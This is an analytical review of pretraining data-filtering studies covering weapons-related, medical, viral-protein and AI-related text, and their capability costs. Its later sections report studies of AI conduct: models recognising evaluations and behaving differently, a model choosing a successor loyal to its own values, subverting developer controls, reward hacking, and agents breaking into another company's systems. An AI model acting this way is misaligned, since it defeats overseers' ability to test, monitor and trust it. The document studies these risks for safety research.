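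Chen and colleagues targeted a wider range of text, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six ways of recognising it. The simplest counted names from a list of terms that warrant caution, and the most expensive used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document against a written policy. The four in between were fastText, a very fast classifier based on words and word pairs; a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples; and two versions of a method that compares the predictions of a general language model with those of one specialised in weapons-related text. That method counts a document as harmful if the specialised model predicts it much better.

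They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples for each. The fine-tuned small model was the best filter. They report the threshold they chose, 0.939, but not the share of the corpus it removed.

### How much of the target knowledge disappeared

The table shows the accuracy of O'Brien and colleagues' models in percent. Besides the models filtered with the Strong and Weak Filters, they trained one that used the classifier to check flagged documents in both phases, and one that used the classifier in the main phase and only the blocklist in the final phase. PIQA tests physical common sense, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

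| Filter | WMDP robust | WMDP cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Strong Filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Weak Filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Classifier, then blocklist alone | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

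On the cloze test, all four filters reduced the model's accuracy to about the level of guessing. On the robust questions, the Weak Filter removed half of the model's accuracy above chance, and the Strong Filter removed 42%. The gap between the two is only 1.4 points on 868 questions, which can easily be luck, and the Strong Filter probably didn't leave more knowledge behind, since it removes more text. The remaining accuracy on the robust questions could come from real knowledge or from leftover skill at eliminating implausible options. The cloze results fit the second explanation better because the cloze test has no options to eliminate, but they aren't conclusive because it is also a harder test.

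Chen and colleagues' filter reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. They describe this as a 33% reduction, which they get by subtracting the 25% that guessing would score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Reporting this as a 33% reduction is reasonable, but the absolute change is only 2.9 points, or about three more wrong answers per hundred questions. Dividing by a number as small as 8.7 also magnifies the uncertainty. If the 0.4 points are standard errors, the 33% figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

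The same calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' models on all 1,273 biology questions gives a reduction of 42% for the Weak Filter and 46% for the Strong Filter. The effects in the two studies are therefore broadly similar in size, although the unfiltered models had very different scores. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model answered 52.8% of those questions correctly. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored far lower on its WMDP questions, and lower than O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology part by always choosing the longest answer. Chen and colleagues' model seems to have had little weapons-related knowledge to lose, and probably not much advanced biology or chemistry either.

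### General ability

O'Brien and colleagues report observing no degradation in unrelated capabilities. Their table supports this for the Weak Filter model, which scored within a point of the unfiltered model or better. The Strong Filter model scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU, a loss of about 9% of the unfiltered model's accuracy above chance, which they call a slight regression in their blog post about the study.

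I would not put much weight on any single number here, since they trained one model per filter.

The model with the classifier in both phases had the least text removed of the four, but it scored almost a point lower on MMLU than the Weak Filter's model. O'Brien and colleagues also give a second set of scores for the unfiltered model, with 51.9% instead of 47.1% on LAMBADA and 45.7% instead of 44.9% on MMLU. Compared with those scores, the Weak Filter's gain on LAMBADA shrinks from 7 points to about 2, and its loss on MMLU grows from 0.1 points to 1. LAMBADA scores seem especially unstable, because the brief fine-tuning on multiple-choice documents raised them by 8 to 10 points.

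Still, the two models trained without any blocklisted text in the final phase have the two lowest MMLU scores, which suggests that the loss is real. It also seems to extend beyond biology. O'Brien and colleagues count four of MMLU's 57 subjects as biology: virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology. If every subject counted equally, scores on those four would have to fall by about 24 points on average to explain a 1.7-point drop in the overall score, and a fall that large would leave a model like this one roughly at the level of guessing. Either scores also fell in other subjects, such as the medical ones, or some of the drop is noise.

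Chen and colleagues tested models on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which they call natural science. Natural science scores fell most when they made the filter too strict. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant drop on any of the five. They chose that threshold after seeing results at several, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to make a filter look slightly better than it is. The mathematics results were too noisy to be informative, since filtering seemed to help at some thresholds and hurt at others.

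For prose and code, they scored each filtered model as 2 minus the ratio of its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) to the unfiltered model's, so a score of 1 means no change. This scale makes small declines in performance hard to see. A score of 0.99 means that perplexity rose by 1% and loss by about 0.01 nats. For a model with a loss of 2 nats and a scaling exponent of 0.05, that corresponds to a compute slowdown of about 1.1, which few developers would call negligible on a large run.

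Neither study directly measures how the cost changes with scale. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, and Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as "medium", so nobody outside Anthropic can plot their result against model size.

### Replacing removed text with harmless text from the same field

Both teams replaced the text they removed. Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool. If that pool had the same mix of subjects as the rest of the corpus, most of the replacements were unrelated to science, and the filtered model was trained on less science overall. For the Weak Filter, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap in the final phase with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, many of which were presumably harmless biology and medicine texts.

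Comparing the Strong and Weak Filters gives an idea of how much this helps, because the two models had identical filtering for the first 500 billion tokens. The model with harmless flagged text in its final phase scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU. It did slightly better on one test of weapons-related questions and slightly worse on the other, so the extra biology apparently didn't restore the unwanted knowledge. The two models that had the classifier in the main phase show the same pattern, with a smaller gain of 0.7 points on MMLU. Two pairs of single runs are limited evidence, but their results agree and the technique takes few resources.

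The replacement text has to be accurate as well as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the specialist papers with deliberately wrong facts and added these versions to the final phase, hoping to make the missing knowledge even harder to recover. Instead, this often raised the models' scores on WMDP. They suspect that the biology vocabulary in the text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

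Replacing removed documents with others from the same field may be harder for the largest developers. O'Brien and colleagues could use documents that had passed the filter because half a trillion tokens is a small sample of the available text. A developer that already trains on every biology paper it can get has no more to add. It can keep harmless papers by using a more precise classifier, but it can make up for the papers it removes only by repeating others or generating new text.

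### Why the best classifier made the worst filter

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on Chen and colleagues' labelled test documents but failed when they added it to the filter, probably because those documents were too easy to classify. They had no labelled pretraining text, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version without safety training generate harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. A classifier could score well by telling these two kinds of exam answer apart. Real pretraining text is much messier, because the useful paragraph may be in the middle of a thesis or forum thread that is mainly about something else. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and that a fine-tuned model can learn the finer distinctions from labelled examples.

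O'Brien and colleagues faced a similar problem, because their labelled documents were almost all scientific papers. They had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They also added about 75,000 real web pages that the blocklist had flagged, and labelled these with Llama 3.3 70B. Including the web pages in the test documents lowered the blocklist's estimated precision from 58% to 44%.

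These errors affect how much harmless knowledge the model loses, as well as its safety. If a classifier misses much of the target domain, the developer has to lower the threshold to compensate, and Chen and colleagues' results show that natural science is lost first. Better classifiers are therefore the most obvious way to reduce the loss, and O'Brien and colleagues expect large improvements. They also trained a model with a much more lenient threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main phase. That model would be a good test of whether a precise filter can work with almost no loss of capability, but they left it out of their results table.

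O'Brien and colleagues also gave their filters an advantage by building the blocklist and training the classifier with a collection of papers that includes the sources of the WMDP questions. A developer worried about actual weapons does not know which papers the dangerous questions will come from, so it would have to filter more broadly and would probably remove more harmless text for the same protection.

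### Expert knowledge that the tests miss

Both studies tested adjacent knowledge mainly with school and university exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and Chen and colleagues' natural science questions also come from MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects of filtering on their general tests as minor, but their claim of no apparent net degradation covers only abilities outside biology.

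Undergraduate exam questions are a poor test of what these filters remove. Thousands of web pages explain how cells divide, and most contain no blocklisted terms, so a filtered model can still learn it from them. A finding about how the immune system responds to hepatitis B might appear in only three papers, all of which the filter removes. We should expect the loss to be greatest for knowledge that few documents contain, which undergraduate exams rarely test.

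O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because those subjects overlap with WMDP. That makes sense if the aim is to separate wanted from unwanted knowledge, but legitimate users would notice the loss first in virology. The reported WMDP scores already reflect part of this loss, but they count it as success. For example, WMDP's questions about viral vectors cover things a gene therapist needs to know. When a filtered model gets them wrong, it has lost a useful ability along with a risky one, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

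So "no significant drop" means only that, at these sizes and with replacement text available, a model can do without the removed documents and still have about the same general knowledge, common sense and command of prose and code. The result is useful, and it surprised O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote in their blog post that removing roughly a tenth of the data had little negative effect on most benchmarks. They now think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But the result doesn't rule out a loss of a point or so on general tests, and it provides almost no evidence about research-level biology.

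Such a loss is even harder to detect when the models' scores are already low. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 550 billion tokens, once their unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions. OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, open models of about the same size with much more training, score 67% and 72%. A model that has learned more specialist biology has more to lose, so the same filter could cause a larger collateral loss in a stronger model even if it caused none in the models O'Brien and colleagues trained.

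A better test would be to measure the models' loss on biomedical papers that the classifier had cleared, because this would test knowledge in as much depth as the papers cover it. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could do this without paying for new training runs.

### Getting the knowledge back

The main argument for filtering despite these losses is that its effects last. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activations when the target topic comes up. Both methods had similarly small effects on general ability. But circuit breaking failed after a little further training, even on unrelated encyclopedia text, while training on the same text did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the topic. Fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of specialist papers did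 improve the filtered models, but they still scored below the unfiltered one.

For the ICLR version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned a filtered model on the removed documents that the classifier had scored highest. The model learned less from them than from the same number of tokens of specialist papers, although they expect the gap to narrow for someone with access to everything the filter removed.

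Because filtering is hard to undo, it also burdens legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory that downloads a filtered model will need a good collection of papers and a fair amount of training to restore the missing virology.

Supplying the information in the prompt is much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of specialist papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt. Filtering therefore fails as a safeguard against anyone who can find the relevant text and give it to the model. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt.

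This weakness also means that legitimate users lose less from filtering if the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only. A virologist with access would lose little on questions that a paper answers directly, but more on questions where the difficulty is knowing which paper to look for. O'Brien and colleagues did not test the second kind of question, because every prompt in their test included the right abstract.

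## What do models lose when text about AI is removed?

A filter on text about AI is meant to protect against the model itself, whereas a biology filter keeps knowledge from a dangerous user. One worry is that a language model learns from novels, news and research papers how an AI is expected to behave, then behaves that way once it is told it is an AI. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this idea in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, writing as TurnTrout (2025). He wanted researchers to compare remedies on small models before a company tried them on a large one. He also calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

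The other worry is that a model learns how its developers test and supervise it, which would help it to behave well only when somebody is checking. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cameron Tice of Geodesic Research, writing as Cam (2026), proposes that developers remove descriptions of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms. He admits that his case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had recognised a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema attributes the increase to growing general ability, which a filter would not change.

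### Training models with and without text about AI

The main experiment concerns the first worry. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, and finally on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. Their unfiltered model started from a checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues had already trained for their biology study.

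For the filtered model, the researchers used a two-stage blocklist that flagged general discussion of AI and unfriendly portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist removed 9.30% of the main corpus and 7.88% of the final phase, and the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating documents that had passed. The filter removed a slightly larger share of the main corpus than O'Brien and colleagues' biology blocklist did. It seems unlikely that nearly a tenth of a general web crawl is about AI or unfriendly non-human characters, so many of the removed documents were probably about something else.

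Tice and colleagues also trained models on about 15 million extra documents written by other language models. These documents, which include fake news articles, lectures and film summaries, describe an AI facing a high-stakes decision. In the "positive" documents the AI acts as its developers would want, and in the "negative" ones it doesn't. The documents made up about 1% of the training text. Some models saw them throughout training and some only in the final phase. Others saw them only in an extra billion tokens added at the end, half of which were synthetic.

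The test has 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, blog posts and podcasts, and the other 1,503 from textbook chapters. The synthetic documents cover only the situations in the first group, so the textbook questions test whether the documents' effect carries over to new situations. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time.

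The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. Every model had the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on about two million example conversations and then preference training.

| Model | Articles, before | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
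| Negative text throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Negative text, final phase | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Negative text, extra billion | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Positive text throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Positive text, final phase | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Positive text, extra billion | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Filtered, positive text throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
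| Filtered, positive text, final phase | 2.3 | 0.8 | 20.4 | 16.1 |
| Filtered, positive text, extra billion | 2.8 | 1.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 |

Filtering alone lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 points on the textbook questions. Adding positive text lowered it by much more. Negative text throughout training raised the rate on the article questions but left it at 40% on the textbook questions.

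Part of the filter's benefit may come from how the test works. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option gets a misalignment rate of 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, which pulls its rate towards 50% whatever it has learned about AI. This preference was moderate for most prompts and probably doesn't explain the whole benefit.

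Post-training shrank the filter's advantage to between 4 and 5 points, but it remained 10 and 13 points when the prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant. Turner's hypothesis is about models prompted this way, which is also how companies usually deploy them. But the open models OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, which Tice and colleagues tested for comparison, made the misaligned choice on only 17% and 15% of the article questions without that prompt. A different training recipe can apparently reduce misaligned choices as much as the positive documents did.

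After post-training, the models trained on negative text throughout ended up better than the unfiltered model. This resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan posts. But the models that saw the negative text late in training stayed worse. Tice and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

### General ability

Tice and colleagues measured capabilities only after post-training, using seven benchmarks: MMLU, PIQA, ARC Easy (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), IFEval (following precise instructions), PopQA (recall of facts) and CUTE (the letters and characters in words). The first row of the table gives the unfiltered model's scores in percent, and the other rows give differences from those scores in percentage points. The averages come from the rounded scores.

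| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (score) | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49.3 |
| Filtered | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 | −1.4 |
| Negative text throughout | −2 | −5 | +2 | −12 | +3 | −2 | −7 | −3.3 |
| Negative text, final phase | 0 | −1 | +1 | −8 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Negative text, extra billion | −1 | 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
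| Positive text throughout | −2 | −11 | −5 | −11 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4.6 |
| Positive text, final phase | −6 | −2 | +2 | −8 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2.1 |
| Positive text, extra billion | −6 | −2 | +1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.9 |
| Filtered, positive text throughout | 0 | −1 | −11 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −2.6 |
| Filtered, positive text, final phase | −1 | −6 | −1 | +3 | +2 | −2 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Filtered, positive text, extra billion | −1 | −6 | +1 | −2 | +1 | −2 | −2 | −1.6 |

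Filtering seems to have hurt performance very little on these tests. The filtered model's average fell by 1.4 points, and half of that drop comes from CUTE, where it is hard to see why missing text about AI would matter. In the three other comparisons, between models with positive text, the filtered version scored higher each time, by 2.0, 1.3 and 0.3 points. These comparisons aren't independent, because some of the models share a pretraining run, but they show no consistent loss.

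The scores are also very noisy. Each PIQA question has two options, so guessing scores 50%. The two models that saw synthetic text throughout training on an unfiltered corpus scored 54% and 55%, while the filtered model with the same positive documents scored 66%. It is very unlikely that a small number of stories about AI would destroy a model's physical common sense only when the rest of the corpus is unfiltered. Tice and colleagues did not have the budget to repeat runs with different random seeds, and they suspect that the order of the training data explains some of the variation.

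Testing only after post-training could also hide damage from filtering. Every model was post-trained on the same conversations about mathematics, science and programming, which may have restored some of what the filter removed.

### Abilities the benchmarks leave out

None of the seven benchmarks covers the fields closest to the removed text, most obviously machine-learning engineering. An AI blocklist is likely to catch tutorials, research papers and forum threads about training neural networks, and a model needs this material to help build one. Yet Tice and colleagues ran no programming test. One of MMLU's 57 subjects is machine learning, but if every subject counted equally, a 20-point fall in that subject would lower the overall score by only 0.35 points, which rounding can hide.

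A narrower filter may avoid this loss. O'Brien, Kitts, Tice and Westover, from Geodesic and Redwood Research, pretrained models with and without text on how an AI might subvert its developers' controls and how to defend against this. They report that the models trained without this text knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This is encouraging for engineering, but general knowledge is the easiest kind to keep, as it is in biology.

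Safety research is a harder case because the domain the filter targets and the useful knowledge are largely the same. Somebody who designs a monitor for AI agents needs to know how agents have evaded monitors before. O'Brien points out that, without filtering, future models will train on detailed post-mortems of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. He says it is unclear how much this would help a misaligned model. The same post-mortems would help a model used to prevent the next break-in, and a filter would remove them from both models' training data. As with virology, the developer could supply the documents in the prompt to trusted users, but this would show the model exactly what the filter was meant to hide.

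A filtered model may also become worse at judging its own conduct. A commenter on the LessWrong post for *Alignment Pretraining* argued that such a filter removes most of what a model can learn about whether an AI's actions are good or bad. The commenter's example was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a trick its developers didn't intend. A model that had never read about reward hacking would probably try it less often. But if it found a trick anyway and training rewarded it, the model would have less of the context it needs to recognise the behaviour as bad and correct it. This resembles the loss of toxicity detection in models trained on clean text, but nobody has measured whether filtering out text about AI has this effect.

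There is some evidence that the filter damaged the model's concept of an AI. Tice and colleagues gave filtered and unfiltered models a personality test, with a prompt telling them they were AIs. Before post-training, the filtered model's answers were closer to random, which made it look worse on psychopathy and other dark traits. Tice and colleagues think the model had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. On the misalignment questions, its misalignment rates moved away from 50%, so it wasn't just guessing there. Post-training removed most of the differences in personality, so this loss may be easy to repair.

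### Filtering or adding text

Adding text looks like a more cost-effective way to change a model's behavior than filtering. Tice and colleagues estimate that a complete run, including post-training, takes about 20,000 processor hours and costs $35,000. Trying a different filter means paying for a new run. The extra billion tokens at the end of training are about 0.2% of the total, or roughly $100 of processor time, plus the cost of writing the documents and repeating post-training. After post-training, the added text lowered misaligned choices on the articles by 20 points, compared with 4 for the filter.

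A developer who is about to train a new model anyway saves less compute, because running a blocklist over the corpus takes very little. But the filter has to be right before training starts, while the developer can test positive documents on a finished model and discard any that don't work. This matters more as models grow. According to O'Brien, Geodesic has since trained Nemotron 120B, an existing model with roughly seventeen times as many parameters, on synthetic documents about misaligned AI. The aim was to confine misaligned behaviour to contexts that contain a special marker. A new filtered pretraining run at that size would take far more compute.

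Adding positive text may also reduce capability. Unfiltered models trained with positive text lost between 1.9 and 4.6 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for the filtered model, although noise could account for much of the difference. When Tice and colleagues used fiction with kind and trustworthy AI characters, it worked much less well than documents written around the test scenarios. The very low misalignment rates may therefore depend on how closely the documents resemble the test questions. Those questions offered only two options, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do over hours of unsupervised work.

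Work on later stages of training also suggests that removing examples is a weak way to remove a behaviour. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied fine-tuning on answers written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not remove behaviours such as blackmail, but keeping the prompts and having a different model write the answers did. Pretraining text is very different from such examples, so this supports Tice and colleagues' result only loosely.

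No amount of positive text makes a model forget how its developers monitor it, so it can't replace filtering for Cam's purpose. Tice and colleagues accept this, and suggest combining positive text with selective removal of the most harmful material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. A selective filter should reduce capabilities much less than a blocklist that removes 9% of the corpus. This advantage will probably grow, since newer web crawls contain more pages that mention AI in passing, which a broad blocklist would also remove.

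## How do the costs change when the same filter is tested on models of increasing size?

O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues each tested filtering on models of a single size, so their results don't show how the capability cost changes with scale. Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on unfiltered text and on text passed through each of three filters. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping adjacent knowledge of biology. They chose medicine because models this small learn too little about weapons to show whether a filter has worked.

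Their definition of medicine covers knowledge useful in a clinic, including symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology. It leaves out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and non-medical genetics. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, because even the largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web pages.

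Each model trained for the compute-optimal length, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute and is usually about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is then about 120 × parameters², so the largest model used roughly 890 times as much as the smallest. The largest run still took only about 4 × 10^20 operations. That is about 1/57 of the usual estimate for one of O'Brien and colleagues' runs and 1/25,000 of 10^25.

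One filter removed whole documents. The second, token masking, left medical tokens readable as context, and the third, token blanking, replaced them with a placeholder.

Token filters need text with every medical word marked, which is not readily available. Rathi and Radford made their own with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so that it covered phrases as well as keywords. They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these labels, and it reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages.

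### How much medicine the models lost

All three filters worked better on larger models. Loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute for the filtered models than for the unfiltered ones, so the compute slowdown grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was around 30-fold for the document filter and over 7,000-fold for token blanking. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, those slowdowns would mean losses about 19% and 56% higher than the unfiltered model's.

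The 7,000-fold slowdown probably lies outside the range that Rathi and Radford measured. Dividing the largest run's compute by 30 gives a matching unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, well within that range. Dividing it by 7,000 gives a model of about 22 million, but the smallest in the series has 61 million. Without extrapolating, the largest slowdown they could have measured at the largest size is about 890. Their list of models includes one with 13 million parameters, which would bring 7,000 within range, but they describe using it only to build a weak classifier.

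Extending the curve to such small models is risky. The vocabulary has about 100,000 entries, so at the smallest model's width of 448, the vocabulary table takes up about 45 million of the 61 million parameters. In a 22-million-parameter model built the same way, the table would take up almost all the parameters, and the model's loss might not fit the curve drawn through larger models. A safer conclusion is that token blanking made the largest model worse at predicting medical text than any unfiltered model in the series.

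Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that measuring by loss favours token filtering. A token-filtered model has not practised producing medical words, so it gives them a very low probability whatever it knows about medicine. They therefore tested their largest models on three sets of medical exam questions, and models with either kind of filter scored near chance on two of them. On the third, a group of medical subjects from MMLU, the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one. Differences between filters are hard to see when scores are so close to chance, but these results are not evidence that one filter is hundreds of times more effective than the other.

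Open-ended questions showed a clearer difference between the filters. Claude Sonnet 4 graded answers to common health questions, and the token-filtered models were correct between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model. When asked how adults get botulism, the model with masked tokens gave bullying and peer pressure as causes. The document filter had a smaller effect.

Larger models need less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to recover the filtered medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured this by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until its loss on them matched the unfiltered model's. Filtering was still harder to undo than RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the target topic. At the largest size, the document filter took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, masking took 3 times as many, and blanking took 13 times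 as many.

### The cost to biology and general knowledge

Rathi and Radford plotted loss against compute for biology and other non-medical text, but they report a slowdown or a change in slope only for medicine. At 1.8 billion parameters, they found no noticeable loss on MMLU questions outside medicine, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. In a single run, the filtered models did very slightly worse on everyday instructions. The MMLU and instruction results cover only the largest models, so they don't show whether the cost rises or falls with size.

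A second team, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), published figures for each model size in *DETER*. They mainly studied a method that trains a model against medical text during pretraining, but they also trained models with filtering alone for comparison. They used the same corpus and definition of medicine as the first team, and four of the same model sizes, but their own document classifier. Their filtered and unfiltered models trained for the same number of steps.

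The table shows how much each filter raised the loss, in nats, compared with no filter. The biology columns give the increase on the correct answers to MMLU's biology questions. The general columns give the increase on web pages that the document filter would have kept. The document filter removed 20% of the corpus. Token blanking removed 15%, except in the largest model, where it removed 20%.

| Parameters | Biology, documents | Biology, blanking | General, documents | General, blanking |
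|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +0.49 | +0.80 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| 224 million | +0.30 | +0.61 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| 521 million | +0.40 | +0.72 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| 1,030 million | +0.44 | +1.01 | −0.02 | +0.06 |

The cost to biology has no clear trend. With the document filter, it falls by 0.19 nats between the two smallest models, then climbs most of the way back at larger sizes, so a test of only the three largest models would suggest that the cost grows with size. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once, so changes of this size could be noise. The cost of token blanking follows the same pattern up to 521 million parameters, then jumps, but the jump coincides with the stricter setting.

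But a constant gap in nats still means a growing slowdown, because the unfiltered model's loss keeps falling. Compute rises about 83-fold from the smallest model to the largest. With an exponent of 0.05, the unfiltered loss would fall by about 20%, so a gap that began at 1% of the loss would end at 1.25%, and the slowdown would rise from 1.22 to 1.28. This increase is small, but the table provides no evidence that larger models make up for the missing biology.

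The biology gaps are also large compared with the general ones. With the document filter, the increase in loss on biology answers was 24% to 35% of the increase on medical answers. With token blanking, it was 25% to 33%. On this measure, blanking removed more medical knowledge and did proportionately more damage to biology. This damage barely shows in the accuracy scores that Rathi and Radford report for their largest models, because a model can become less confident in a correct answer and still choose it.

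Part of the problem is that the document filter removed far more than medicine. The 5% of the corpus that Glarou and Jaggi's classifier scored highest was 94% medical and contained about half of the medical documents. If medical documents are of average length, medicine makes up about 9% of the corpus, so at least half of the 20% the filter removed was something else. Much of that was presumably biology, the subject most easily confused with medicine. In the smallest model, the document filter raised the loss on biology abstracts 1.3 times as much as it raised the loss on medical papers.

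### Proteins from viruses

The clearest evidence of a flat cost comes from models trained on protein sequences rather than text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained each size on about 315 billion tokens. The filter targeted viral proteins, because models trained on them could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

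Removing viral proteins from the training data did more damage to predictions about viral proteins as the models grew. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models' losses stayed within 0.008 nats of each other at every size. When the models predicted how mutations affect non-viral proteins, growing from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the correlation with laboratory results by 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it. In a third test, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, filtering improved the two largest models' results on non-viral proteins by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

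This experiment covers a wider range of sizes than the medical ones, and the result is much less noisy. It shows that the cost can stay near zero as models grow when the filtered data contributes little to a model's performance in other domains. Medicine and biology overlap far more than viral and non-viral proteins do. The non-viral test set was a sample from the whole rest of the corpus, so it is comparable to general text in Glarou and Jaggi's table, where the cost was also small. The result on this set could hide a larger loss on the few non-viral proteins that most resemble viral ones.

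*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists among the field's open questions how filtering data in one domain affects ability in another and how to scale data curation to larger models.

### Wasted text and wasted compute

About half of the text that Rathi and Radford's document filter removed was not medical. The filter flagged 18% of documents, so if these were of average length, it unnecessarily removed about 9% of the corpus. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so well over half of all documents had some medical content and still passed the filter.

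Token filters avoid both problems. Rathi and Radford tested token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, varying the threshold so that each kind removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology. This fits Glarou and Jaggi's finding that the two kinds of filter did proportionate damage, because a document filter would have to remove much more text to suppress medicine as strongly as their token filter did, and would damage biology more as a result.

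However, token filtering wastes compute. When a document filter removes a page, another can replace it in the training run. A token filter leaves the page in place, so the model still processes the masked or blanked tokens but learns nothing from predicting them. If 15% of tokens give no training signal, a compute-optimal model performs about as well as it would with 15% less compute, a slowdown of 1/0.85, or about 1.18. For a model with a loss of 3 nats and an exponent of 0.05, this raises the loss by about 0.025 nats, close to the rise of 0.02 to 0.03 in Glarou and Jaggi's table.

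This part of the cost depends only on the share of tokens filtered, so the slowdown it causes should be the same at every scale. Filtering 20% of tokens should cause a 1.25x slowdown, equivalent to a loss increase of about 0.03 nats, but the loss of Glarou and Jaggi's largest model rose by 0.06 nats. Some of the excess may reflect the intended loss of medical ability. Pages that survive a document filter still contain some medical words, and a token-filtered model predicts those words badly, increasingly so as it grows. Part of the apparent damage to general ability would then be damage to medical ability. A single run at a changed setting can't separate this effect from noise.

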